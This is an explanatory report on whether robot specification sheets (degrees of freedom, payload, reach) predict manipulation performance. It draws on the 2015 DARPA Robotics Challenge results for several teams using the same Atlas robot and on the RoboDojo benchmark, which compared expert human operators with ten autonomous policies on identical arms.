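# Do hardware specifications predict what a general-purpose robot can do?

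## What a specification sheet says, and what it would mean for it to predict performance

A robot's specification sheet is the manufacturer's list of its physical figures, usually including height, weight, number of joints, the mass the arms can carry, reach, speed and battery life. A general-purpose robot is one that its maker sells for many jobs instead of one fixed job. Most of those jobs involve manipulation, which means handling objects. The hard cases are open-ended, meaning that the objects vary and nobody has arranged the room to suit the robot.

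Makers present these robots largely through their specifications. When the Chinese company AGIBOT launched a humanoid called the A3 Ultra in July 2026, AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026) listed its height, its weight, its 51 driven joints, a payload of 5 kg per arm and a running time of up to eight hours. Such figures are appealing because they are easy to compare and check. A buyer can compare two sheets in a minute, whereas trying both robots on site takes far longer. An investor can chart joint counts from year to year, and an official writing a procurement or safety rule needs thresholds that somebody can check. Most of these people care about the figures only as a guide to whether the robot can do a task, such as packing an order or emptying a dishwasher. How well the figures predict that has to be tested against evidence.

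### One robot's sheet

Robot.com, a San Francisco company that also operates delivery robots, sells a humanoid called R-noid that rolls on wheels instead of walking. These are the main entries in its *Product Specs* (2026), dated 14 May 2026:

| Entry | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Height, weight | 1.7 m, 90 kg | Size and mass of the whole robot |
| Wheel base | 0.55 m | Spacing of the wheels, which affects stability |
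| Arms | Two, 7 DoF each | Independent ways each arm can move |
| Arm length | 0.82 m | How far an arm extends (end points not given) |
| Arm payload | 4 kg per arm | Mass each arm can carry (conditions not given) |
| End effector | "Modular" | The part that touches objects; customers can change it |
| Torso, neck | 4 DoF, 2 DoF | Movement of the body and head |
| Vertical workspace | 0–1.9 m | Heights the robot can work at, from the floor up |
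| Top speed | 2 m/s | Fastest travel, presumably of the base |
| Battery | 3 hours | Running time on a charge (activity not given) |
| Computers | AMD Ryzen 5, NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | Processors that run the software |
| Sensors | Depth cameras, lidar, ultrasonic units | What the robot can detect around it |
| Operating modes | Autonomous, VR teleoperated | Who or what controls the robot |

DoF stands for degrees of freedom, the independent ways a mechanism can move. The International Organization for Standardization's draft robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2025) reserves the term for a body moving in space, which has at most six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to put a tool at any position and angle within a region. A seventh lets the elbow swing aside while the tool stays still, which helps the arm reach around obstacles.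 ISO advises against using "degree of freedom" for a robot's own motion because people confuse it with the number of joints, but the industry still uses it to mean that number.

An actuator is a motor or other device that drives a joint. The end effector is the part at the end of the arm that touches objects, such as a two-jaw gripper, a suction cup or a hand with fingers. R-noid's sheet lists the end effector only as "modular" and gives no figures for it, even though this part has to hold every object.

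In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, in this case through a virtual reality headset. In autonomous operation, software called a policy, usually a trained neural network, turns camera and sensor readings into movements. Robot.com lists both modes but does not say what share of its work R-noid does in each.

The sheet also contains no task results. The company's launch statement, *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), cites 19 "deployable tasks" and a live packing deployment at a golf course. It also names the policy, π0.7, a Physical Intelligence model that turns images and written instructions into movements. The statement does not report how many attempts R-noid made at any of the 19 tasks or how many it completed. Omitting such results is ordinary practice. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), for a much stronger humanoid, names part sequencing, machine tending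 and order fulfilment as suitable work but gives no results for them.

A result would normally be a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task. Researchers often publish a progress score instead, which gives partial credit for steps completed. The two can differ widely. For example, a robot that finishes three of four equal steps on every attempt has a progress score of 75% and a success rate of zero. Either number also needs a count of interventions, meaning any human help during a run, whether a remote takeover, a reset or a repair. Without that count, readers cannot tell how much of the work the robot did itself.

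ISO's definition of a robot includes the control system, so the figures in the table describe only part of the product. The table lists the processors but doesn't show how well the policy that runs on them has learned to pack, pick or fold.

### Six joints or twelve

Even a joint count can mean two things. Active degrees of freedom (DoF) include only joints that a motor drives separately. Total DoF also include coupled joints, which move only when another joint moves them, and passive joints, which have no drive of their own. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, gives the example of a widely used hand with 6 active and 12 total DoF, and notes that vendors mix the two conventions.

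The hand made by the Chinese company Inspire Robots has twelve joints, but a controller can move only six of them independently. *Open-TeleVision* (2024), a paper on remote control of humanoids, describes the joints. Each of the four fingers has one motorised joint, at the knuckle, and a rigid linkage makes the next joint bend with it. The thumb has two motorised joints at its base and two more that follow through linkages. The hand can close around a bottle well enough, but no command will bend a fingertip while the knuckle stays straight.

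A buyer might compare this hand with one from AGIBOT. *Dexterous Hand*, a user guide from the robot maker Galaxea, lists the Inspire model as having 6 DoF and 12 joints. AGIBOT's *OmniHand 2025* page advertises "16 Degrees of Freedom", and the parameter table further down lists 10 active and 16 total. The AGIBOT hand therefore has 10 active DoF to the Inspire hand's 6, or 16 total to 12. A buyer who compared the advertised 16 with the Inspire hand's 6 would conclude that the AGIBOT hand had nearly three times the freedom of movement.

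Whole-robot totals have a similar problem. R-noid's arms, torso and neck add up to 20 DoF, excluding the base and the customer's choice of end effector. Boston Dynamics gives only a total for Atlas, 56, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference is in the fingers, which is probably the part that matters for handling small objects.

### What 4 kg per arm means

Payload is the mass that a robot or arm can carry under specific conditions, but makers often don't state those conditions.

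Consider R-noid holding 4 kg at the end of a horizontal, fully extended arm. The load on the shoulder is a torque, or turning force, equal to the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint:

4 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.82 m ≈ 32 N·m

If the robot bends its elbow and brings the object in to 0.4 m, the same 4 kg produces about 16 N·m. Robot.com does not publish the arm's own weight, but a 5 kg arm with its mass centred halfway along would add another 20 N·m at full stretch. Lifting the object with an upward acceleration of 2 m/s² raises the payload's share from 32 to about 39 N·m.

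The torque a joint needs to hold still is τ(q, m) = τ(q, 0) + m·k(q), where q is the arm's posture, m is the payload, and k(q) is the leverage that the posture gives the payload over that joint. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) uses a version of this relation to map which postures an arm can hold. The torque rises linearly with the payload, but the rate depends on the posture, so a payload limit given as a single number of kilograms depends on an assumed posture.

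Makers and designers do not all assume the same posture. Manufacturers typically derive payload ratings from the worst posture, according to Pasricha, Koh and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamics-Compliant Trajectory Diffusion for Super-Nominal Payload Manipulation*, so much of an arm's strength goes unused in other postures. Their test arm, a Franka Panda, has a nominal payload of 3 kg, but with software that planned around the torque limits, up to 67.6% of its workspace remained usable at 9 kg. *Sim4RAD* (2026), a toolkit for designing arms, is less strict. It sizes the motors' continuous torque for a payload held within half the arm's length, and treats the worst posture as a momentary peak. R-noid's specification sheet doesn't state which method Robot.com's engineers used, but if they worked as *Sim4RAD* does, the robot could hold 4 kg for long periods only within about 0.41 m of the shoulder.

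Duration matters because a motor holding a weight draws current the whole time, and the heat in its windings grows roughly with the square of the torque. Holding the 4 kg at 0.82 m instead of 0.4 m therefore produces about four times as much heat, counting only the payload's torque. Some makers publish figures that reflect this. Boston Dynamics' Atlas can lift 50 kg for an instant, 30 kg for sustained periods and 20 kg with one hand, and heavy lifting cuts its battery life from four hours to two. The arm on the company's four-legged robot Spot lifts up to 11 kg, but *Arm and gripper specifications* lists its continuous capacity as 5 kg, with the arm extended half a metre in air at 22 °C. Honda's *Multi-fingered hand* page lists a fingertip force of 50 N for up to 150 seconds. Unitree, a Chinese maker of low-cost humanoids, warns in a footnote to its *G1 Brochure* (2025) that the arm's maximum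 load "varies greatly" with how far the arm extends.

The end effector's weight and grip also limit what a robot can lift. ISO's term "rated load" covers everything at the end of the arm, including the tool. For the xArm7, a seven-joint arm, *Implicit Contact-Rich Manipulation Planning for a Manipulator with Insufficient Payload* (2023) gives a payload of 3.5 kg bare and 1.87 kg with a gripper attached, so the gripper takes up nearly half the rating. Grip can be the tighter limit. AGIBOT's OmniHand carries 1 kg typically and 2 kg at most, for a rigid 5 cm object with the palm facing up, so on an arm that can lift 4 kg the hand would set the limit. Pasricha and colleagues fixed the heavy payloads rigidly to the arm because their gripper could not hold them reliably.

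A payload figure may understate what a robot can lift with its arm bent and overstate what it can lift with its arm extended and a heavy gripper attached. A buyer therefore cannot correct the error by lowering every figure by a standard amount. The figure becomes useful once the maker states the posture, speed, duration and end effector it applies to.

### Three things "predict" can mean

Even if a maker supplies all of those conditions, the claim that specifications predict ability is still ambiguous, and people who argue about it often mean different things. Let S(b, c, t) be the success rate of a body b, under control c, on a task t. Apart from naming some processors, a specification sheet describes only b.

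One claim is that a figure on the sheet limits what the robot can do. If the task is to put a 15 kg sack on a shelf and the arm cannot produce the torque, S is zero however well the robot is controlled. This is the most defensible reading, and it is enough for some purposes. A safety official, for example, may want to know the worst that R-noid could do in a collision, and a 90 kg robot moving at 2 m/s carries 180 joules of kinetic energy whatever software it runs. But published ratings are often more cautious than the physical limits, and a robot can sometimes slide or tip an object that it cannot lift.

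A much stronger claim is that a robot is guaranteed to succeed within its listed limits, so that it will handle any object that weighs less than 4 kg and is within reach. In the notation, S is close to 1 for every task inside those limits, under any control the maker might reasonably ship. Hardly anyone would defend this claim if asked directly, but a buyer who rules out a robot for weak arms and then orders the strongest one left, without a trial, is acting as though it were true. A single robot that repeatedly fails at a task well within its limits would refute it.

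The third claim is a statistical one, that better figures tend to go with better results across many robots. This can be true even if many individual robots are exceptions. An investor who treats joint counts as a sign of progress is probably making this claim. Research on robot hands offers some evidence for it. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025), a review of 125 papers, found that more complex mechanisms go with a wider range of demonstrated tasks.

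A trend of this kind may be a poor predictor of how a particular robot will perform. A correlation of 0.7 would be impressive in this field, but it would still leave about half of the variation in results unexplained. The hardware may also not be what causes the better results. A company that can afford a 20-joint hand can usually afford more training data and more engineers, and these could account for the difference. In that case, a customer who paid extra for the joints alone would gain little.

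Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* that both academic papers and commercial specifications commonly infer dexterity from joint counts, ranges of motion, actuator counts and speed. Those measures describe what a hand could do, but they do not test whether it keeps hold of an object while its fingers change position.

### Comparisons that can separate body from control

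Watching one robot do one task cannot show whether its success is due to its body or its control. To find out, researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other.

The simplest way to test whether a specification sheet predicts performance is to keep the robot's body the same and change its control. If several teams program identical robots, or several policies run on the same arms, every entrant has the same specification sheet. Any difference in results too large to be luck must then come from something the sheet leaves out. A wide spread in results is evidence against the claim that specifications guarantee performance, and it limits how well any trend across robots can predict a single case. Hardware could still matter, since a better body might have raised every score.

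The reverse comparison, which keeps the control and changes the body, is difficult because a policy learns to command particular joints from particular camera positions. Researchers cannot simply move it from a hand with 6 motors to one with 16. Pei calls this mismatch the embodiment gap and divides it into differences in shape, the meaning of commands, sensor input, forces and timing. "The same control" therefore often means the same training method applied afresh to each body, and one body may suit that method better than another. A cleaner comparison changes one feature of a single machine. Liconti and colleagues, for example, have people operate versions of one hand with different numbers of joints. Simulation makes both kinds of comparison easier but introduces a sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the physical robot.

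Putting a person in control also helps show why a policy failed. The fault could lie with the policy or with the arms, gripper or cameras. If a human operator then does the task through the same arms and cameras, the hardware was good enough and the policy was at fault. The operator's success rate is a lower bound on the best success rate any controller could achieve with that hardware.

An operator's performance is only a lower bound on what the hardware can do, though, so a failure proves much less than a success. The operator may be new to the system, may have a narrow or delayed view of the scene, and usually can't feel what the robot touches. The interface alone can determine whether the operator succeeds. In one user study that Pei summarises, people who controlled a robot hand through camera-based tracking of their own hands never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. In the same study,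 people collected 17.2 times as many successful demonstrations with a teleoperation system called DexDirect as with another called AnyTeleop.

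## The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015: one robot model, several teams

In June 2015, seven teams ran the same robot model, the Boston Dynamics humanoid Atlas, through the same course in Pomona, California. Each team used its own software and human operators. This was the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched after the Fukushima nuclear accident to speed up work on disaster-response robots. Sixteen other teams brought different machines, so the results show how much scores varied both within one robot model and across models.

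The Atlas used in the challenge was mostly hydraulic, stood about 1.8 m tall and weighed about 180 kg. Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic line in 2024. The payload figures in the previous section are for a later, electric Atlas.

### The course and the operators

Each robot had one hour for eight tasks: drive a utility vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in drywall, complete a surprise manipulation task, cross debris or rough ground, and climb stairs. Each completed task earned one point. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that each team had two tries and that DARPA counted the better one, using time to break ties. The surprise task involved a large switch on the first day and moving a plug from one socket to another on the second.

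DARPA also restricted the radio link to imitate a disaster site. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018), operators could never send the robot more than 9,600 bits per second. The robot could send back 300 megabits per second outdoors, but indoors it was limited to 9,600 bits per second apart from one-second bursts at the full rate. These bursts became more frequent during the run, and after 45 minutes the full rate was available continuously. Over the slow link, Schwarz's team at the University of Bonn received one 160 × 120 pixel image per second.

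Human operators therefore had a poor view, yet they still made many of the decisions. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected voluntary reports from the teams and concluded that no robot was either fully autonomous or fully teleoperated. Typically, an operator marked an object such as the valve in an image or a 3D scan, and software planned a movement that the operator could correct. The legged robots balanced by themselves. However, Calvert (2026), who was co-pilot for the second-placed team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), describes its run as "scrupulous direct teleoperation" in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. The two accounts probably differ over whether automatic balance and footstep planning count as autonomy. Either way, the scores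 measured software and operators together. The winning robot took more than 44 minutes to do all eight tasks, which Calvert estimates a person could do in under five.

The course was also more predictable than a stranger's kitchen, because the teams knew the vehicle model, the type of valve and the kind of door handle in advance. Most programmed their robots for those and little else.

### Seven scores for one robot model

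The last two columns below give the Atlas teams' results from DARPA's final standings. The other columns give their scores in two earlier rounds, both in 2013.

| Atlas team | Virtual round, June 2013 | Trials, December 2013 (of 32) | Finals points (of 8) | Finals time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 20 | 8 | 50:26 |
| MIT | 34 | 16 | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | 39 | 11 | 7 | 56:06 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 11 | 5 | 49:00 |
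| ViGIR | 27 | 8 | 3 | 48:49 |
| Trooper | 24 | 9 | 2 | 42:32 |
| HKU | – | 3 | 0 | – |

The Atlas teams' scores covered the full possible range, from zero to eight. They averaged slightly higher than the scores of the sixteen teams with other robots (4.6 points versus 3.8) and had a similar standard deviation (3.0 versus 2.8). These estimates are rough because there were only seven Atlas teams, but somebody who knew only that a team had an Atlas could have predicted very little about its score.

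IHMC's perfect run also showed that an Atlas could physically do everything on the course. So the model's basic strength, reach and number of joints can't fully explain why other Atlas teams missed tasks, although a team's particular robot might have been faulty or equipped differently.

Scores varied less among teams that shared other robot designs. Four teams ran versions of THORMANG, a humanoid from the South Korean company Robotis, and scored 1, 3, 3 and 4. The two teams with Hubo robots scored 6 and 8. These groups are too small to settle much, but their scores are a reason not to conclude from the Atlas results that the robot made no difference.

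Luck alone is unlikely to explain the spread among Atlas teams, because they ranked in a similar order in earlier rounds. In the virtual round, the teams controlled a simulated robot, so nobody's hardware could break or overheat. Six of the Atlas teams in the finals appear among the leading scores that DARPA (2013) published for that round. Their order by those scores matches their order by finals points two years later, with MIT and WPI-CMU tied in the finals. If the two rounds were unrelated, a match that close would occur about once in 360 times. DARPA (2013) also published the December scores for the top eight teams, and these are in a similar order. Some teams changed members between rounds, but whatever made them good at controlling a simulated robot seems to have carried over to the real one.

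### Where the comparison falls short of an experiment

DARPA gave its Atlas robots to teams that had done well in the virtual round, rather than assigning them at random as a controlled experiment would. This probably narrowed the spread in results, since teams with weaker software never received an Atlas. Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* counts six finalists with a DARPA-provided Atlas, so the remaining Atlas team obtained its robot another way.

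The teams also differed in funding. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA VRC Challenge Results* lists Trooper and WPI, which later joined with Carnegie Mellon, among the teams that entered the virtual round without DARPA money. IHMC, MIT and TRACLabs had DARPA money from the start. WPI-CMU eventually matched MIT on points, so early funding did not decide the result, but teams with more money could still have hired more engineers and practiced more.

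The teams' Atlas robots also differed slightly, because teams chose their own hands and added their own sensors. At the 2013 Trials, IHMC used a hook and an iRobot hand together, and fitted eight-inch extensions to the arms for the debris task. Atlas could not turn its head from side to side, so IHMC's programmers combined images from the head camera and wide-angle chest cameras into one view that the operator could look around in. WPI-CMU mounted cameras on the wrists and knees. For the finals, IHMC also modified the car, because Atlas was too big for the driver's seat. The robot sat on the passenger side and pressed an extra pedal, which worked the car's own pedal through a hydraulic link.

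Breakdowns added further differences. Atkeson and several co-authors, who were on the WPI-CMU team, write that their Atlas ran for hours or at most days between failures. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, so the team came to regard the two-handed methods it had developed for the drill task as a big mistake, even though they were more robust when both arms worked.

The teams also had different aims and amounts of practice. IHMC rehearsed several times a day in the last couple of weeks before the competition. WPI-CMU chose to aim for points instead of speed, and finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit, so its slower time is weak evidence that its software was slower.

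The small number of attempts is probably the most serious weakness. In Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the team reports succeeding on each task in more than four out of five attempts in practice. Suppose a team has a 90% chance on every task and each outcome is independent. Its chance of a perfect run is then

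0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

and its chance of at least one perfect run in two tries is about 68%. At 80% per task, those figures drop to 17% and 31%. A strong team could easily have missed a perfect score by bad luck, and a single fall could cost it several points by using up time or damaging the robot. IHMC itself scored seven points on the first day and eight on the second. A difference of one point between two teams therefore means little, though the gap between eight and two is harder to put down to chance.

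### DRC-HUBO, Atlas and CHIMP

Three teams completed all eight tasks with very different robots. KAIST, a South Korean university, won with DRC-HUBO, a humanoid that could walk or kneel and roll on wheels at its knees and ankles. IHMC's Atlas had two legs and no wheels. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue team came third with CHIMP, which had powered tracks on all four limbs and rested on its two hind tracks while using its hands.

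Schwarz and colleagues estimated how long each stage took from videos of the best runs. The surprise task is missing here because CHIMP's best run was on the first day and the other two were on the second.

| Stage (seconds unless stated) | DRC-HUBO | Atlas (IHMC) | CHIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 50 | 90 | 117 |
| Getting out of the car | 253 | 293 | 836 |
| Door | 70 | 142 | 524 |
| Valve | 42 | 197 | 55 |
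| Cutting the wall | 612 | 624 | 813 |
| Debris or rough ground | 71 | 240 | 111 |
| Stairs | 275 | 288 | 298 |
| Moving between tasks | 856 | 793 | 491 |
| Official total (min:s) | 44:28 | 50:26 | 55:15 |

Wheels and tracks gave a clear advantage on one task. Teams could choose between pushing through loose debris and walking over tilted cinder blocks, and the robots with wheels or tracks chose the debris. KAIST's DRC-HUBO finished in 71 seconds and CHIMP in 111, while IHMC's Atlas took 240 to walk over the blocks. The difference between DRC-HUBO and Atlas on this task accounts for nearly half of the six minutes by which IHMC trailed KAIST. Yet DRC-HUBO was the slowest of the three between tasks, because it spent time switching between standing and kneeling. On the stairs, CHIMP drove up on its tracks and Atlas walked, and their times were only ten seconds apart.

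Four of the top five robots combined legs with wheels or tracks. The fourth and fifth were Bonn's Momaro, which had four legs ending in wheels, and RoboSimian, a four-limbed robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. This is decent evidence that the design of the base mattered, which a joint count would not show. It is less clear that wheels prevented falls. CHIMP fell despite a design meant to avoid that risk. Aero, another wheeled robot, also fell and scored nothing. DRC-HUBO and Momaro almost fell, while WPI-CMU's two-legged Atlas did not fall in either run. Atkeson and colleagues judge that among the robots that attempted every task, only CHIMP and this Atlas would have got through both days without people physically rescuing them.

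Motor cooling also affected what the robots could do. KAIST fitted DRC-HUBO's joint motors with air cooling, which let them carry heavy loads for longer. Momaro's off-the-shelf motors overheated under high torque, a problem a buyer could not have foreseen from a peak torque figure. Momaro completed seven tasks in 34 minutes, faster than any other team's robot that scored seven points, and had 26 minutes left for the stairs. Schwarz and colleagues did not attempt them, because a delay while one leg was raised could have overheated the motors and toppled the robot. Momaro later climbed stairs in the laboratory in 149 seconds.

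Smaller hardware details also mattered. Atlas had a limited range of ankle movement, and Atkeson and colleagues judged its feet small compared with those of other two-legged robots. In the 2013 Trials, robots whose knees could bend backwards did very well on a ladder that gave Atlas a lot of trouble. Atlas originally had six-joint arms, and WPI-CMU found it much easier to plan arm movements after the change to seven joints. Joint counts were therefore relevant to performance, but nobody could tell from the count alone which joint was missing or how far each one moved.

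KAIST's leader, JunHo Oh, was cautious about the victory, saying that first prize did not make DRC-HUBO the best robot in the world.

### Simple hands

Most teams used simple hands. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* reports that 15 of the 25 teams that qualified used underactuated hands (fewer motors than joints, like the Inspire hand) with three or four fingers. None of the other ten used a fully actuated human-like hand (a motor for every joint). Only 23 of the 25 teams competed.

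Momaro's run shows why simple hands were enough. To open the door, its operators placed a hand under the handle and raised the whole robot on its legs. To pull the large switch down, they closed the hand halfway around the lever and lowered the robot. To cut the wall, they chose the tool that needed switching on only once and added a bump to one finger to press the trigger. The plug was harder, and even with extra finger segments the robot needed several attempts and almost ten minutes, including travel from the previous task.

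The tasks mainly required a robot to hold, push or turn things, not to roll a small object between its fingers or sort cutlery by touch. The teams' choice of hands therefore shows that a complex hand was unnecessary for this course, but not that one is unnecessary in a home.

### What went wrong

IHMC's first fall resulted from a physical limit combined with operator error. When Atlas stepped forward and down, its rear ankle could reach the end of its range. The robot's weight then shifted to the front edge of that foot, and the controller could no longer keep it balanced. IHMC's engineers had already worked around this by making the robot lean forward and stand taller. On the first day, the operators did not realise that one step down from the cinder blocks needed this adjustment, and the robot fell backwards. After a reset, the same robot crossed the blocks with the adjustment on.

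The robot fell again on the stairs. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition attributes this to rushing, a programming bug and body oscillations that the first fall had probably caused. The falls also shifted parts of the robot's chest and upset its calibration, so the team went more slowly on the second day. In the laboratory, the robot had taken under 40 minutes to complete every task except driving.

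All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that extensive testing on replica courses had missed. KAIST had problems because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot fell while leaving the rough ground after its software misjudged the height of the floor by 4 cm. These robots were often capable of the movements they failed to make, but their control failed when conditions changed slightly.

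Atkeson and colleagues expected the robots to be the main problem in the contest but came away thinking it was the operators. They call operator errors the "biggest enemy of robot stability and performance" at the event, though they also credit operators for much of what went well. Their evidence is mostly self-reported, and teams may be more willing to admit a wrong command than a poor design, or the reverse. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) were more systematic in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They compared how each team controlled its robot with the team's task attempts, times and critical incidents. They also found that the way people and robots worked together affected performance, particularly how work was balanced between the operator and the robot and how sensor data was combined. But this was a correlation across teams that differed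 in many other ways.

Because people were so involved, the finals can't separate the effect of good software from that of good operators. The RoboDojo benchmark avoids this problem by running autonomous policies on identical arms. NIST, the US standards agency, designed DARPA's tests, and its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* describes the 2015 contest as the last rigorous comparison of humanoids. Humanoids have improved considerably since then. Calvert reports that IHMC's current humanoid, Alex, gets through doors automatically in tens of seconds. Alex has a new body as well as new software, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

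## RoboDojo: the same arms driven by people and by ten autonomous policies

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a robot manipulation benchmark that scores human operators and autonomous policies separately on the same arms. As of 3 July 2026, expert operators had completed every task on the physical robots. The best of ten policies had completed 12.8% of its attempts, and the weakest had completed none.

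### The arms, the tasks and the scoring

The physical half of the benchmark uses three set-ups, each with two arms, grippers and three cameras (one above the table and one on each wrist). Each set-up uses a different model of arm and has its own six tasks.

| Arms | Tasks |
|---|---|
| ARX X5 | Put test tubes in a rack; load a toaster and set bowls on a plate; lay out a steak and fill a pot; collect fruit and pour it out; cover blocks and uncover them by colour from memory; fill and close a safe |
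| Piper | Stack blocks and cover them; fill a pen holder; put objects in a basket; plug in a charger and its cable; stack bowls; stand a bottle upright |
| Piper X | Sort objects; take apart a Lego structure; hang mugs on a rack; pack a backpack; sweep up blocks; put the cap on a pen |

To collect training data, four operators moved a "leader" pair of arms by hand while the robot's arms, which were the same model, copied them. They recorded 100 successful demonstrations of each task, or about 18 hours of data in total. The organisers then trained ten pretrained policies further on these demonstrations, separately for each set-up. Each policy was tested on the same kind of arm used in the demonstrations.

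Each policy made 180 attempts, 10 at each task. Before each attempt, an evaluator laid a see-through image of the planned starting layout over the live camera picture and moved the objects until the two matched. Curtains and fixed lamps kept the lighting constant. An attempt ended automatically after one and a half times the length of a slow demonstration. Three people then scored the video independently, without knowing which policy they were watching.

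These controls make RoboDojo a much tighter comparison than the DARPA finals. They also make its test setting much more orderly than a home, so the policies' tasks were easier than open-ended manipulation.

### Ten policies and one perfect score

| Controller | Attempts completed (of 180) | Success rate | Progress score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | – | 100% | 100 |
| π0.5 | 23 | 12.8% | 22.9 |
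| InternVLA-A1 | 13 | 7.2% | 12.0 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 8 | 4.4% | 9.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 7 | 3.9% | 7.9 |
| X-VLA | 6 | 3.3% | 7.6 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 3 | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| π0 | 3 | 1.7% | 5.8 |
| StarVLA-α | 3 | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 1 | 0.6% | 1.6 |
| DM0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The ten policies succeeded in 67 of 1,800 attempts, and 33 of those successes came from one task, stacking bowls with the Piper arms. Six of the 18 tasks had no successes from any policy. One of the six was plugging in the charger, which human operators did with the same model of arm. The policies earned no partial credit in 100 attempts at it.

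This is direct evidence that a robot can fail at a task within its listed limits. The Piper arms have the strength, reach and grip to plug in a charger. Their specification sheet is the same whether a person or a policy controls them, so a buyer could not have predicted either result from it.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between π0 and π0.5, two generations of policy from Physical Intelligence. The organisers trained both on the same demonstrations, for the same number of steps and with the same number of examples per step. The older π0 completed 3 attempts and the newer π0.5 completed 23. The arms were the same, so they can't explain any of the difference, but luck may explain some of it because each figure comes from a single training run per set-up.

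The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret because the training settings varied. For example, the organisers trained DM0 and GalaxeaVLA on 32 examples per step, compared with 256 for π0.5. DM0's developers might have got better results from it. The test also left out some strong policies, including π0.7, the newer Physical Intelligence model that R-noid uses. The 12.8% is therefore the result for the best of these ten policies under the organisers' training, and other policies could have done better on the same arms in July.

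Chen and colleagues also repeated the whole physical test three times with three of the policies. The overall success rates were stable, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, but results for single tasks varied much more. On filling the safe, π0.5 had the same success rate in two runs, but its rate in the third differed by 40 percentage points. With 10 attempts per task, a policy's score on any one task is at best a rough measure of its ability.

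### How the policies failed

Many attempts stalled partway. When filling the pen holder, π0.5 earned a progress score of 28 but never completed the task. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to poor alignment, trouble handling contact between objects, and an inability to recover from small mistakes.

Policies also often carried on without checking that the previous step had worked. In one simulated task, the robot has to pass a thick card from one hand to the other and push it into a slot. Many policies fumbled the hand-over or the alignment and then made the pushing motion anyway, whereas a person would notice and try again.

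Another problem was jitter, or small, rapid, unwanted movements. It appeared both in policies that command the joints directly and in those that command the gripper's position, so Chen and colleagues suspect that the policies' predictions don't vary smoothly enough from one moment to the next. DM0 was the worst case, and moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely and sometimes step in for safety.

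These explanations come from watching the robots. Nobody fixed one fault at a time to see how much the scores improved, so it is unclear how much each fault matters. But a basic lack of strength or reach is an implausible alternative, given what the operators did with the same arms.

### How much the operators' score proves

S, as defined earlier, was 1 on all 18 tasks when an expert operator controlled the arms, but averaged 0.128 when π0.5 did. The hardware was therefore sufficient for these tasks, and π0.5's lower score was due to its control.

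However, the perfect score partly reflects how the organisers chose the tasks. They needed 100 successful demonstrations of every task, so they could only include tasks that people could already do with these arms. This ruled out lifting a 15 kg sack or rolling a small screw between two fingertips, and made it very unlikely that hardware would limit the score. If the organisers had instead drawn tasks at random from a list of household chores, the operators would probably have failed some of them because of the arms' limitations. RoboDojo therefore doesn't measure what share of household chores a pair of Piper arms could do under ideal control.

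The operators were also unusually well prepared. Each had spent more than 1,500 hours controlling real robots and had helped to collect the demonstrations, so they presumably knew where each arm was weak and how to work around it. The finding that the arms can do the tasks still holds, but a customer who planned to run the robot by teleoperation shouldn't expect new staff to match these operators.

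The policies saw the table through three cameras, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether the operators used those cameras or looked at the table directly. If they looked directly, their success shows that the arms and grippers were adequate for the tasks, but not that the cameras were. Some of the policies' poor alignment could then be due to what the cameras failed to show.

The most important limit is probably that a robot arm can be good enough for an expert operator and still hold back a policy. The policies received camera images and joint and gripper positions, but no touch or force readings. A person can usually see whether a plug has gone in, but a policy might do much better with a force sensor in the wrist, even though the operators managed without one. If so, a buyer who had concluded from RoboDojo that only software matters would miss a hardware change that would raise the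 success rate. Testing this would require running the same policy on the same tasks with a better-equipped arm, which RoboDojo did not do.

### Earlier robots with a person in control

Roboticists used human operators to test robot bodies long before RoboDojo. In the late 2000s, a group at Stanford University built PR1, a wheeled robot with two arms, and filmed it tidying a living room while a person controlled it remotely. The film was reasonable evidence that the mechanical parts of a household robot were already adequate for some chores and that the missing part was software. But the robot worked slowly, and because the film showed selected successes without a count of failed attempts, it established only that a body of that kind could do those chores at least once.

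Tesla's *We, Robot* event in October 2024 is a more ambiguous example. Several Optimus humanoids mixed with guests, served drinks and held conversations, and many viewers thought they were acting autonomously. Bloomberg reported that Tesla employees had remotely controlled some of what the robots did, although the robots could walk without outside control. Tesla did not publish a breakdown, so it is hard to tell how much of any given task the robots did on their own.

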